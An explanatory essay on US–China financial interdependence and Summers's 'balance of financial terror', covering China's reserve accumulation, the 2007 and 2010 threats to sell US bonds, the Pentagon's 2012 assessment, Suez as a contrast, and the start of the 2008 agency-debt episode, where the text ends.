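# US–China Financial Interdependence and the "Balance of Financial Terror"

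## What the balance of financial terror is and how it came about

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, introduced the phrase "balance of financial terror" in 2004 to describe how the United States financed itself. Americans were buying far more abroad than they sold there, and foreign governments, above all those of Japan and China, lent them the difference. Those governments could stop lending at any time, but the belief that stopping would hurt them too was reassuring. China's lending then grew enormously, and many observers came to see the relationship as a mutual hostage arrangement, in which each side holds something the other would lose if it behaved badly. China could damage the United States by selling its American bonds, but doing so would also damage its own savings and the market for its exports. China's recorded holdings are now well below their peak, and the two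 governments have fought two tariff wars in the meantime, so the idea can be checked against events. Some proposals now apply the idea to advanced AI, by deliberately giving rival powers shared stakes in it.

### Where the dollars came from

When an American retailer buys shoes from a factory in Guangdong, it pays in dollars, but the factory's workers want renminbi, China's currency, so the owner sells the dollars to a bank. Such sales by thousands of exporters would normally push up the renminbi against the dollar and make Chinese goods more expensive in the United States. In the early 2000s the People's Bank of China, the central bank, prevented this by buying the dollars at a fixed price with newly created renminbi. To keep the new money from feeding inflation, it took much of it back by selling its own bills to Chinese banks, an operation called sterilization. The dollars went into China's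 foreign exchange reserves (the foreign-currency assets that a central bank holds, partly to manage the exchange rate). The State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which manages the reserves, put most of them into American bonds. It bought Treasuries, the debt of the US federal government, and agency debt, the bonds of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and similar bodies.

This process leaves the central bank with dollar assets and renminbi debts. If the renminbi later rises against the dollar, the assets lose value relative to the debts.

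Chinese leaders accepted that exposure mainly for the sake of jobs. Nicholas Lardy, an American specialist on China's economy, told Ip (2004) of the *Wall Street Journal* that exporters were pressing the leadership not to let the currency rise, and that the leadership thought political stability depended on job growth. The reserves also served as insurance. Several Asian governments had run short of dollars while defending their currencies in 1997 and 1998, and none wanted to repeat the experience. Asian central banks' reserves grew from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion between 2001 and 2003, partly in reaction to that crisis, according to GlobalCapital's *Imbalances threaten world economy*. The magazine reported that Summers thought reserves had already grown beyond what prudence could explain.

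China's central bank also had to buy dollars from people who moved money into the country because they expected the renminbi to rise. Xia and Chen (2006), writing for a research center that advises China's cabinet, attributed the long-run growth of reserves to the movement of American industry toward cheap labor and large markets, but they thought that expectations of a revaluation were adding short-term pressure. Roubini and Setser (2005), in *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?*, saw the same thing across Asia, where reserves were growing by far more than the region's trade and investment income could account for.

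China built up its reserves quickly. It added $56 billion in 2001 and $74 billion in 2002, according to *An Essay on the Revived Bretton Woods System* (Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber, 2003). The fullest account of later years, *Power and Financial Interdependence* (2024) by Brad Setser, an economist and former US Treasury official, gives additions of roughly $250 billion in 2005 and more than $450 billion in 2007. Total reserves rose from about $600 billion at the end of 2004 to well over $1.8 trillion by the middle of 2008, or above $2 trillion including the dollars that Beijing had moved to state banks. Reserves grew from about a third of GDP to about half over the same years, even though China's economy more than doubled in dollar terms.

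The US Treasury's net issue of notes in fiscal year 2007 was $134 billion, less than a third of what China added to its reserves that year. So much of China's money went into agency debt, and by mid-2008 it held slightly more long-term agency bonds ($527 billion) than Treasuries ($520 billion). To diversify, China's reserve managers cut the dollar's share of reserves from its 2005 level of 79%, but the total was growing so quickly that, by Setser's calculation, they still had to add about $1 trillion in dollar assets over four years.

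By this point the United States needed a lender, China needed customers and a dollar that held its value, and neither country could easily replace the other. Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, reported in *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (2005) that the US current account deficit, the gap between what the country pays abroad and what it earns there, reached $666 billion in 2004, about 5¾% of GDP. Roubini and Setser calculated that the world's central banks had financed about 90% of the 2003 deficit. This lending kept American interest rates lower than they would otherwise have been, though economists disagreed about how much. In testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Setser (2006) put China's holdings of US debt at close to $700 billion and estimated that its current account surplus had grown from about $35 billion in 2002 to $220 billion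 in 2006. Late that year the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Moritz Schularick coined the word "Chimerica" for the pairing of Chinese saving with American spending.

### Summers's warning

Summers used the phrase in a speech at the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, on March 23, 2004. He found "something odd about the world's greatest power being the world's greatest debtor," and he was mostly concerned about who the creditors were. Private investors had financed the American deficit in the late 1990s, but by 2004 a handful of governments were financing it, and their decisions were discretionary and political.

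He acknowledged that Japan and China had little incentive to dump Treasury bills, given what that would do to their own economies. He called this a powerful argument, and a reason for a prudent person not to feel immediate alarm. But he did not think US policy could prudently depend on "a kind of balance of financial terror" to prevent sales that would threaten the country's stability.

In October Summers returned to the subject in a lecture for the Per Jacobsson Foundation. He defined the phrase as a situation in which Americans rely on the cost to others of not financing the deficit as assurance that the financing will continue, and admitted that the term might overdramatize the problem. According to the lecture summary in the IMF's *The U.S. Current Account Deficit and the Global Economy* (2004), the deficit was running above $600 billion a year and absorbing close to two-thirds of the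 combined surpluses of all surplus countries. Summers thought the deterrent was probably real but that it was unwise to need one, so it is a mistake to cite the phrase as a recommendation of the arrangement.

Many people in 2004 thought even this too gloomy. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, pointed out that foreign central banks held close to $1 trillion of US debt, which was small next to the total volume of trading in it. Most of their holdings were also short-term securities, whose yields tend to follow the Fed's own decisions. On the other side, Ip collected cases in which governments had put politics ahead of income. Arab states gave up revenue to embargo oil deliveries to the United States in 1967 and again in 1973. The United States itself used financial pressure in 1956, refusing to let the International Monetary Fund help Britain defend the pound until British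 troops left Suez. Rahm Emanuel, a Democratic congressman at the time, complained that Washington had given China "veto power over our economic and security independence." The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since Greenspan's point concerned how much damage a seller could do and the embargoes concerned whether a seller would accept damage to itself.

Setser points out that the comparison with nuclear weapons is also loose. Both Cold War superpowers had the same kind of weapon, but the American government owned almost no Chinese bonds, so it could not respond to a sale of China's large holdings of American bonds with a sale of its own. China would instead have suffered through trade. If its selling pushed the United States into a slump, Americans would buy fewer Chinese goods, and China's economy relied on American demand much more than the American economy relied on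 Chinese demand.

### The case that the system was a stable bargain

Six months before Summers's speech, Dooley and his co-authors had looked at the same flows and found nothing unusual. They compared them to the Bretton Woods system, the postwar arrangement under which other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar. In the 1950s Europe and Japan kept their currencies undervalued, restricted capital flows, exported to the United States and accumulated dollars. Once they had rebuilt, they let their currencies float. In their view, Asia had now taken the place of Europe and Japan, with the United States again at the center.

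So the return on the bonds hardly mattered to the buyers. Asian governments bought American securities to finance the gap when their exports exceeded their imports, and the three economists wrote that the governments' appetite for these securities was "for all practical purposes, unlimited." They conceded that this strategy was second-best. A country would do better to have both competitive factories and good investments, but if it had to choose, it might sensibly choose the factories. Lending also gave Asian exporters some protection, since a United States that had trouble financing itself might turn to trade barriers. Dooley and colleagues expected the arrangement to last perhaps ten more years for the existing group of Asian exporters, because more than 40% of China's population had yet to move out of farming. They thought India would follow.

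In a 2004 sequel subtitled *Collateral for a Total Return Swap*, the same three economists proposed that China's reserves served as collateral for foreign investment in China. The Chinese government could seize a factory that a foreign company built there, but the American government could refuse to honor the Treasuries that China held. By exporting goods and keeping the proceeds in American bonds, China had in effect posted security against mistreating foreign investors. In a total return swap, one party receives the full return on a risky asset and the other receives a fixed rate of interest, with collateral to cover a default. Here, foreign investors received the profits of Chinese factories, and China received the modest interest on Treasuries. Using the collateral that private markets demand on such contracts, the economists calculated how much security the foreign investment in China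 would require, and the result was close to China's actual position.

The match in size is weaker evidence for the collateral theory than it looks, because holding down the renminbi would have produced very large reserves whether or not anybody wanted collateral. Private collateral also normally stays locked up until the contract ends, whereas China could sell its Treasuries on any trading day. And much of the foreign investment in China came from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies had no assurance that Washington would cancel Chinese bonds on their behalf.

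Roubini and Setser argued that the system was unstable. US financing needs were growing faster than central banks' willingness to lend, and the lenders' eventual losses grew with every month that adjustment was delayed. They estimated that a 33% rise in the renminbi would already cost China 10% of its GDP, and that the loss could easily pass 20% by 2008. They also thought sterilization on such a scale was hard to sustain, and expected the unsterilized money to feed inflation and a lending boom. No institution bound the participants. The United States had made no commitment to protect the dollar's value, and a central bank could leave at any time. They saw a meaningful risk that the system would unravel before the end of 2006.

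The system did not unravel. In 2007 Setser conceded, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chastened prophets of doom*, that the core claim of Dooley and his co-authors had held up. The title comes from Summers, who had called himself a chastened prophet at a Council event and observed that the financial balance, like the nuclear one, had so far been fairly stable. Dooley, Folkerts-Landau and Garber (2014) later reported in *The Revived Bretton Woods System's First Decade* that the system had also survived the 2008 crisis, though they were assessing their own forecast.

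China's continued lending to the United States does not by itself show that fear of losses on its bonds restrained it, because China would also have kept buying dollars if it had cared only about exports. Telling these explanations apart requires a dispute in which China had something to gain from selling.

### When a stake restrains its holder

Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) did much to shape Cold War thinking about deterrence (using a threat to stop another party from acting), took the strategic concept of a hostage from the old practice of rulers exchanging hostages. A ruler who sent his son to live at a rival's court made his promise to keep the peace believable, because the rival could harm the son. Schelling regarded the nuclear balance of terror as a modern version of this practice, with whole populations as the hostages.

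Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied contracts, applied the idea of hostages to business in 1983. A buyer who posts a bond, or builds a plant that will be useless if the deal collapses, gives the seller reason to trust them. Williamson also warned that the party holding the hostage may find a pretext to keep it, so the best hostage is precious to the giver and worth little to anyone else. Treasuries do badly on this test because the United States would save money by refusing to pay China, though it would frighten its other lenders.

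In 2006 He Fan and a colleague named Zhang, economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote that trade surpluses and reserves "have put Asian economies in a position as hostage." Their idea was more passive than Schelling's, because a sudden fall in the dollar, for whatever reason, would inflict a huge loss on East Asia even if nobody made a threat. They also complained that constant sterilization left central banks little room for independent monetary policy. They advised reducing this exposure, which is a problem for any theory that treats it as a durable guarantee of peace.

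The condition under which a stake restrains the government that holds it can be written in one line:

G < p × (L − W)

Here G is what the government expects to gain from a hostile act, net of its other costs. L is the loss it would suffer if its whole stake remained exposed, W is the part of that loss it can avoid by withdrawing beforehand, and p is the probability that the act causes the loss. If a government expects to gain $10 billion from an act, thinks there is an even chance of losing $30 billion, and can't withdraw any of the money in time, its expected loss is $15 billion and the stake deters it. If it can withdraw half beforehand, the expected loss falls to $7.5 billion and the stake no longer deters it. Only losses caused by the act count, because a government that would lose the money anyway has no reason to hold back to protect it.

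In Summers's version, China's own selling lowers the price of its bonds, so the probability of a loss, p, is close to one, but the size of the loss, L, is only the fall in value. In the collateral theory, the loss comes from Washington cancelling the bonds, so L is nearly the whole stake, and p depends on how willing an American government would be to do that.

### The loss in figures, 2007–2010

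In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The balance of financial terror, circa August 9, 2007* (2007), Setser estimated that China held about $1 trillion of US bonds, roughly a third of its GDP. He added at least $100 billion held in the state banks to the central bank's reserves of $1.34 trillion, and assumed that 70% of the total was in dollars. In *U.S. Debt to China* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Drezner testified that a 10% rise in the renminbi would mean a book loss on the reserves equal to 3% of GDP.

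The two figures are consistent. If the renminbi rises 10% against the dollar, a dollar bond loses about 9% of its value in renminbi, since 1/1.10 is about 0.91. Nine percent of $1 trillion is about $90 billion, or 3% of an economy of about $3 trillion. Drezner was speaking two and a half years after Setser, when reserves had reached $2.4 trillion and the economy had grown to about $5 trillion. About two-thirds of the reserves were in dollars, so dollar reserves were still about a third of GDP. Roubini and Setser's 2005 estimate, a loss of 10% of GDP from a 33% rise, implies much the same ratio.

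With L equal to $90 billion in the condition, the bonds would restrain Chinese leaders from any hostile act worth less than $90 billion to them if they were certain it would bring on a 10% rise in the renminbi. If they saw a 50% chance of that rise, the threshold would fall to $45 billion. If they could also sell half of the exposed dollars at the old price first, it would fall to about $23 billion, less than 1% of China's GDP. Selling that many dollars first would have been hard in 2007. Others would have noticed, and if China kept buying foreign currency to hold down the renminbi, it would have had few places besides the euro to put the proceeds.

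A book loss in renminbi does not reduce the amount of American goods China can buy with the bonds, but it mattered because the central bank had borrowed renminbi to acquire the bonds and because losses on foreign investments were a sensitive subject in China. Officials at China's sovereign wealth fund drew heavy criticism when shares of Blackstone, an American investment firm, fell 40% after the fund bought a stake. Drezner expected a move out of the dollar to cause far larger losses.

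Setser's more serious objection to treating the $90 billion as a deterrent was that China would lose the money anyway. He expected the dollar to fall against the renminbi eventually, and each new purchase added to the loss, so in purely financial terms China would have done better to stop lending and take the loss at once. He compared China to a bank that keeps lending to a failing company to postpone the write-down. If he was right, most of the loss should not count as a deterrent, since keeping the peace would not have prevented it.

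That left the harm to exporters, and Setser judged in 2007 that exporters' interests, rather than the value of the bonds, had been driving Chinese policy. If he was right, the size of the portfolio is a poor guide to how much it restrained China. He thought China was unlikely to cut off the United States, except in a confrontation over Taiwan. A trade dispute might be worth a few billion dollars to Beijing, but its claim to Taiwan is a matter of sovereignty to which Chinese leaders have never assigned a dollar value, and no plausible loss on a trillion dollars of bonds is certain to outweigh it.

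## Chinese threats to sell dollar assets in 2007 and 2010

During a trade dispute in the summer of 2007, the US Senate was considering a law against China's currency policy, and two Chinese researchers raised the possibility of using China's dollar reserves in response. In early 2010, after the United States announced an arms sale to Taiwan, a Chinese general suggested dumping American bonds.

### The currency bill and the "bargaining chip"

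Four senators, the Democrats Max Baucus and Charles Schumer and the Republicans Chuck Grassley and Lindsey Graham, introduced the currency bill on June 13, 2007. American law relied on a finding of currency "manipulation," a label that the Senate Finance Committee's *Finance Panel Passes Bipartisan Currency Legislation* (2007) described as outdated and politically charged. The senators wanted to replace that finding with penalties that would grow over time. American companies could cite a country's currency practices when seeking anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices. After a year without reform, the US Trade Representative would have to open a case at the World Trade Organization, and the Treasury would have to consult the Federal Reserve and other central banks about intervening in currency markets. Grassley called the bill "a velvet glove with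 a steel fist inside," according to China Daily's *US pass on China currency stirs Senate action* (2007), and Baucus thought the full Senate might vote on it by September. The Finance Committee approved it 20 to 1 in late July.

Xia Bin, who headed financial research at the cabinet's advisory Development Research Center, was the first to mention the reserves. In a speech around the beginning of August, he said they should serve as a "bargaining chip" in talks with the United States. He added that China did not want trouble in the global financial order.

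He Fan, who had described Asian economies as hostages to the dollar a year earlier, made a different argument in the state-run *China Daily* on August 7. He was assistant director of an institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and he wanted the renminbi to rise slowly. He warned that a dramatic rise would force the central bank to sell dollars, which might cause a "mass depreciation" of the dollar. The sales he described would therefore have resulted from China doing what Congress wanted. American diplomats doubted that a rise would force any sales. In the U.S. Embassy Beijing's *Reassurance on Foreign Exchange Reserves* (2007), a cable to Washington, they pointed out that a central bank that intervenes less might buy fewer dollars without selling any.

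On August 8 London's *Daily Telegraph* combined the two men's remarks into a story about a "nuclear option" and a "concerted campaign of economic threats." Its reporter wrote that both had given interviews and that Beijing often announced policy changes through think tanks. Grassley sent the article to reporters the same day, along with a letter asking the Chinese ambassador to confirm that the comments were not official policy. The Senate Finance Committee's *Chinese officials' comments on currency* (2007) contains the article, the letter, and Grassley's warning that such threats would harden opinion against China and would not stop the United States from acting. AFP (2007) reported that President Bush told Fox News it would be "foolhardy" for China to try to push down the dollar, though he doubted that the report came from President Hu Jintao's office. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called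 the idea absurd.

Chinese officials played down the remarks over the following days. On August 12 an unnamed central bank official told the state news agency Xinhua that China was "a responsible investor" and that dollar assets were an important part of its reserves. A deputy governor of the central bank had already assured a visiting US Treasury official that Xia's comments did not reflect government policy. A *Financial Times* report, reproduced in Econbrowser's *China, Reserve Accumulation, and (Further) Threats to Financial Stability*, described Xia as "a well-known maverick." He Fan told the embassy that the *Telegraph* had never interviewed him, that he had drafted his article months earlier, and that no Chinese official had ever threatened to use the reserves as a political weapon.

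Neither man helped manage the reserves, and He's account makes a coordinated campaign unlikely but doesn't rule one out. *China Daily* had attacked the Senate bill as protectionist in its main editorial eight days before it ran He's article, so the editors may have chosen the timing even if He did not. Tripoli (2007), reporting for the American radio program *Marketplace*, observed that people say little in public in China without at least tacit approval. Simon Derrick, a currency strategist at Bank of New York Mellon, told Tripoli he saw the remarks as a test of how the United States would react to pressure.

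Most analysts did not expect China to sell. A strategist at the bank ABN Amro said that China would hurt itself by selling, and Menzie Chinn, the economist who runs Econbrowser, told the *Washington Post* that the threat was not credible. Derrick was more worried, because credit markets were already nervous about American subprime mortgages. That nervousness would also make it hard to attribute any movement in the dollar or bond prices that week to the two Chinese economists' remarks.

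The bill never became law. The Finance Committee published its written report on December 14, four months after the *Telegraph*'s story, but the full Senate did not vote on the bill. China's reserves probably had little to do with this. The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Responds to Critique of Currency Bill, Says Dialogue Isn't Enough* (2007) records that Paulson and other members of the administration had called the bill the "wrong approach" within about a week of the committee's vote, so their opposition predated the *Telegraph*'s article. Paulson said he feared that sanctions would set off protectionist laws around the world. The need for Chinese money may have led the administration to prefer talks to sanctions well before anyone called the reserves a bargaining chip, but its public arguments were about trade.

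### What would have followed if China had stopped buying

In his August 2007 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Setser considered what would happen if China carried out the threat. In his scenario, Congress passed a law that hurt Chinese exporters, and China responded by no longer buying American debt. Econbrowser argued that China could push up American interest rates just by halting its purchases, without selling any assets, because the United States had a large current account deficit to finance.

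It was uncertain how far interest rates would rise. In June Setser had told a congressional committee that a Chinese move out of long-term American securities could raise them by as much as half a percentage point, an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China's Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2013). If higher rates caused an American slump, the first in China to suffer would be exporters, whom the new law had already hurt.

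If China sold its dollar assets, it would still run a trade surplus, and its central bank would still buy foreign currency to hold down the renminbi. It would have to invest the money somewhere, and the main alternative was the euro. Heavy buying would drive the euro up against the dollar. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve would cut short-term interest rates to support the American economy, which would weaken the dollar further. Setser told his readers to imagine a euro worth two dollars.

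Beijing would then have to decide whether to keep the dollar peg, its policy of tying the renminbi closely to the dollar. If it did, the renminbi would fall along with the dollar. Exporters might make up some of their lost American sales in Europe, but European governments would object. Imports would cost more in China. The central bank would have to do even more sterilization, and it would be taking losses on euros as well as dollars. Putting all its new money into euros would also push down the dollar, and the renminbi with it.

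Beijing could avoid this by letting the renminbi rise against the dollar, but that would hurt the exporters a third time. China's retaliation against the law would also give Congress the stronger renminbi it had wanted from the start.

Setser's reasoning is persuasive if Chinese leaders valued a cheap renminbi more than punishing Washington. If they had already decided to let the currency rise, which He Fan and Setser both thought was in China's interest, they could have stopped buying dollars and presented the change as retaliation at little extra cost. But Setser expected them to keep pegging to the dollar and financing the United States even if Congress passed a law they disliked.

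His evidence was from the summer of 2005, when CNOOC, a state-controlled Chinese oil company, bid for the American oil company Unocal and opposition in Congress effectively blocked the purchase. This was a serious grievance for China, whose leaders wanted secure supplies of energy. China already had hundreds of billions of dollars it could have used to retaliate, but it bought more American bonds instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, its recorded Treasury holdings grew by about $87 billion in 2005 and by the same amount in 2006.

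China also kept buying dollar assets after August 2007. That October, the Economic Policy Institute calculated in *China escalates dollar purchases to depress value of yuan* (2007) that China was adding $43 billion a month to its reserves, roughly double the pace of 2006. The institute expected about $350 billion of the year's total to go into American debt.

### Arms for Taiwan

Setser had thought Taiwan was the one issue over which China might cut off financing to the United States. In late January 2010 the Obama administration announced a $6.4 billion arms package for the self-governing island, which Beijing claims. China condemned the sale and said it would sanction the American companies that supplied the weapons. The two governments were already arguing about hacking, trade, the renminbi and Obama's plan to meet the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader.

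On February 8, *Outlook Weekly*, a Xinhua magazine, published interviews with three officers of the People's Liberation Army, Major Generals Luo Yuan and Zhu Chenghu and Senior Colonel Ke Chunqiao. Luo, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wanted a package of military, political, diplomatic and economic "counter-punches", including "dumping some U.S. government bonds." He thought China's growing strength made a tougher response inevitable. Zhu wanted more military spending. In 2005 he had caused an uproar by suggesting China could use nuclear weapons if the United States fought over Taiwan.

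The officers had no more authority over the bonds than Xia Bin or He Fan. Reuters noted in *China PLA officers urge economic punch against U.S.* (2010) that the army has no role in setting policy for the reserves and that the officials in charge had given no sign of selling. The US State Department answered that a sale would undermine China's own investment of nearly $800 billion in Treasuries, according to ThinkAdvisor (2010).

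Luo's goal was also more ambitious than Xia's. Xia wanted to deter Congress from passing a law. Washington had already announced the arms sale, so a threat to sell bonds could succeed only by making the administration cancel the arms sale. Schelling called this compellence, the use of a threat to make another party change what it is already doing. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the other side has to back down in public.

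China did not dump its Treasury bonds in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's Treasury holdings rose from $894.8 billion at the end of 2009 to $1,160.1 billion at the end of 2010. The increase of $265.3 billion was the largest of any year from 2003 to 2012. These totals come from the US Treasury's monthly data on cross-border holdings (TIC), which record securities largely by where they are legally held and so can miss bonds that China keeps with a bank in another country. The $798.9 billion that Reuters quoted for October 2009 comes from an earlier set of estimates that does not match the later one. Year-end totals also cannot rule out a few weeks of selling in the spring, but if China did sell then, it bought back far more than it sold before the end of the year.

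Something other than fear of losses may have held China back, since it had returned to a strict peg after 2008 and Setser's dilemma applied to a military dispute just as it had to a trade dispute. The episode is more informative about the United States, because the Obama administration announced the arms sale even though China had been the largest foreign holder of Treasuries since September 2008.

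### Resisting pressure and applying it

Drezner quoted Luo's remark in his testimony on February 25, 2010, two and a half weeks after it appeared. He thought policymakers had exaggerated the power of credit, an argument he had set out at length in *Bad Debts* (2009). A state with large savings does not need to borrow, which makes it harder for other states to pressure. Using credit to pressure another government is more difficult, and how well it works depends on the target.

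A creditor's financial pressure can work on small states. In 2007 China's reserve managers bought $300 million of Costa Rican bonds, and China gave $150 million in aid, in exchange for Costa Rica switching diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. Drezner gave several reasons why great powers rarely give way to such pressure. A creditor can impose only limited costs on a large economy. A great power that expects further conflict with the same rival is also less willing to concede. And a creditor can gain serious leverage over a debtor only by lending it so much that the creditor's own fortunes depend on the debtor's. Drezner joked in a 2009 talk that owing China a couple of billion dollars is your problem but owing it $2.3 trillion is China's, according to the Strauss Center's *Bad Debts* (2009).

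Drezner found very few cases in which China's wealth had changed American policy. He saw no appreciable effect on American rules for sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), on fiscal policy, or on policy toward intellectual property, openness to trade, Taiwan, naval surveillance or Iran. At most, he thought, China had got American officials to tone down their criticism of its human rights record and Obama to postpone a meeting with the Dalai Lama, which by February 2010 Obama was planning to hold anyway. Drezner also thought that China's recent belligerence had set off a mild backlash in the United States, and he remarked on how convenient it was that threats to dump dollars always came from people without influence over economic policy.

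China had done better at resisting pressure over its currency. From 2006 it effectively prevented the International Monetary Fund from discussing whether the renminbi was misaligned. Congress demanded a faster rise, but China let the currency climb by about 9% in the two years to August 2007, a pace that suited its exporters. China did not need to threaten to sell bonds to do this, because it wanted nothing that the United States could easily withhold.

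Drezner, however, looked for American policies that changed, or failed to change, in China's favor, so he could not count policies that American officials never proposed because they were worried about their creditor. Such caution, if it existed, would probably show up in small matters such as a softer speech or a postponed meeting, which is where he found China's only gains.

This possibility worried Setser (2008) in *Sovereign Wealth and Sovereign Power*. He called American reliance on other governments for money "an underappreciated strategic vulnerability," as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations in *CFR Report Warns of Risks to U.S. of Dependence on Foreign Governments*. He argued that the longer this reliance lasted, the greater the risk that the need for credit would limit what the United States could do. Many of the lenders did not share American foreign policy goals. Setser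 (2008) also wrote in *U.S. External Debt and Power* that American banks, short of capital, were turning to China, Singapore and the Persian Gulf. He wanted the next president to make reducing the dependence a priority.

Setser described a risk that would build up over time, while Drezner judged the record up to 2010. China's failure to extract large concessions by then is therefore only weak evidence against Setser. But a theory that officials quietly censor themselves is hard to test unless one of them admits it.

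Hillary Clinton worried that relying on China as a creditor made it harder for the United States to be tough with it. As a senator in 2007, she wrote to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke that the size of foreign holdings meant the country could "too easily be held hostage" to decisions made in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo. In February 2009, on her first trip to China as Secretary of State, she thanked the Chinese government for its confidence in Treasuries and urged it to keep buying them. The next month, according to a leaked State Department cable, she raised the challenges of China's economic rise over lunch with Australian Prime Minister Kevin Rudd and asked, "How do you deal toughly with your banker?"

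Her question is good evidence that a senior official felt constrained, and it fits the softer language on human rights that Drezner noticed. It does not show that the constraint changed any of her decisions. Ten months after the lunch, the administration she served approved the arms for Taiwan.

### The Pentagon's assessment

Talk of selling bonds returned in August 2011, when Ding Gang, a senior editor at the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, wrote that it was time for China to use its "financial weapon" and tie its Treasury holdings to American arms sales to Taiwan. American legislators were already uneasy. A bill from Senator John Cornyn and Representative Sam Johnson would have required the president to report quarterly on the country's foreign creditors and to draw up a plan whenever one of them posed an unacceptable risk. Congress later included a more modest requirement in the defense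 authorization act for fiscal year 2012, which ordered the Secretary of Defense to assess the security risk of the federal debt that China held.

Defense Secretary Leon Panetta sent Congress a five-page report in July 2012. The Pentagon concluded that using Treasuries to coerce the United States "would have limited effect" and would probably do more harm to China. A sudden sale could disrupt the market and raise interest rates for a time, but the Federal Reserve was "fully capable" of buying whatever China sold. China would lose money on its remaining bonds and damage its reputation as a reliable financial partner. The Pentagon therefore judged that the threat was not credible and gave China no deterrent in peacetime, in a crisis or in a war.

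The months after Ding's editorial gave this some support. According to Treasury data reported in The City Wire's *Pentagon: China's U.S. debt holdings aren't security threat*, China's recorded holdings fell by $163 billion, or 12%, between July and December 2011. Over the same period, the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from 2.8% to 1.88% because Europe's debt crisis led other investors to seek safety. Even if Beijing intended the sales as a lesson, they did not raise American borrowing costs.

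The Pentagon found that the bonds offered China no deterrence, meaning that a threat to sell them could not stop the United States from acting. Drezner held the same view. When he wrote that financial power increases a state's ability to deter, he meant that a creditor can resist pressure, which China could do without selling any bonds.

The argument that self-interest would stop China from selling its bonds is weaker in a war. Derek Scissors, a China analyst at the Heritage Foundation, thought China's holdings were a side issue in peacetime, but he told reporters that if a conflict started, China would attack the US bond market and accept the losses. Those losses might matter little to China compared with Taiwan, and if it expected to lose the bonds anyway once fighting began, it would have a strong reason to sell first. So in a war the Pentagon could not count on China's self-interest,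 but the Federal Reserve could still buy the bonds, as it could in any other sale.

### Why financial pressure worked at Suez

Financial pressure has forced a major power to retreat before, as when Washington kept the International Monetary Fund from helping Britain in the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, Britain, France and Israel attacked it against President Eisenhower's wishes. Britain had committed itself to a fixed rate of $2.80 to the pound, so it had to use its dollars to buy pounds whenever holders sold them. Heavy selling that November quickly shrank Britain's reserves. Britain agreed to a ceasefire within days of landing its troops, and in early December, still without a loan, it agreed to withdraw them. The Fund then lent it the money.

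Washington's pressure worked because Britain needed dollars, which it could not create, and only a few institutions could supply them in the weeks available. The United States, by contrast, borrows in its own currency, which the Federal Reserve can create, and it had no fixed exchange rate to defend in 2007 or 2010. Eisenhower also risked very little, because refusing to support a new loan did not reduce the value of anything the United States already owned, whereas selling dollar assets would have lowered the value of about a trillion dollars of China's own savings.

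France took part in the same landings and faced the same American displeasure, but it had arranged its credit from the Fund beforehand and was much less exposed. This suggests that Britain gave way because it needed dollars immediately. Conceding was also easier because Britain was an ally that expected to keep relying on Washington. In Drezner's account, great powers are reluctant to concede to a rival because doing so invites further demands, a risk Britain did not face in giving in to a friend.

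China might have come closer to Eisenhower's position if other lenders had joined it, since Drezner found that financial power works best when creditors act together. At the end of 2012, China held 7.4% of US federal debt, or 12.3% excluding debt held by the government's own trust funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The next largest foreign holder was Japan, which relied on the United States for its defense.

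## The 2008 crisis and China's holdings of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt

In August 2008, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were close to failing, Russia, another large creditor, may have asked China to join it in selling the companies' bonds. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, later wrote that Russia had made this proposal and China had turned it down. Setser considers the market for these bonds, rather than the Treasury market, the most important test of the balance of financial terror.

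### Bonds with an assumed guarantee

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought home loans from the banks that made them. They paid for some by issuing ordinary bonds and bundled others into mortgage-backed securities, which pass homeowners' monthly payments on to investors. On these securities, they promised to cover any payments that homeowners missed. Agency debt includes both the bonds and the mortgage-backed securities.

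Private shareholders owned Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the companies' bonds carried a notice that the US government did not guarantee them. Investors assumed that the government would pay anyway. Congress had chartered both companies to support the housing market, Fannie Mae had begun as a federal agency, and the Treasury had standing authority to lend to them, though only small sums compared with their debts. Most investors also could not imagine companies that large defaulting. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Too Chinese (and Russian) to fail?*, written in July 2008, Setser put the agency debt outstanding at about $5 trillion. Private investors had stopped buying other mortgage securities by then, so new American home loans depended heavily on the two companies. He thought the assumed guarantee had turned American mortgages into something a central bank could hold in its reserves.

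The best count of China's share comes from an annual survey in which American custodians report each security they hold for foreigners. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2009), China held $1,205 billion of U.S. securities on June 30, 2008, including $527 billion of long-term agency debt. Of that debt, $369 billion was mortgage-backed securities and $158 billion was ordinary bonds. China was the largest foreign holder of both kinds, with about 7.5% of all long-term agency debt outstanding.

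These figures are approximate because the survey, like the monthly data, can miss bonds held through other countries' banks. The agency category also covers smaller bodies such as Ginnie Mae, whose securities the government does guarantee, so not all of the $527 billion depended on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Treasury published the survey's results in April 2009, so American officials did not have them during the crisis. The monthly data available in July 2008 implied $422 billion, though Setser guessed correctly that the real total was between $500 billion and $600 billion.

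### From July to the takeover

In July 2008 investors began to doubt that the two companies had enough capital to absorb their mortgage losses. Paulson asked Congress for help, and by the end of the month he had authority to put unlimited amounts of capital into them in an emergency, according to a Bloomberg story that the blog Reality Lenses (2008) reposted.

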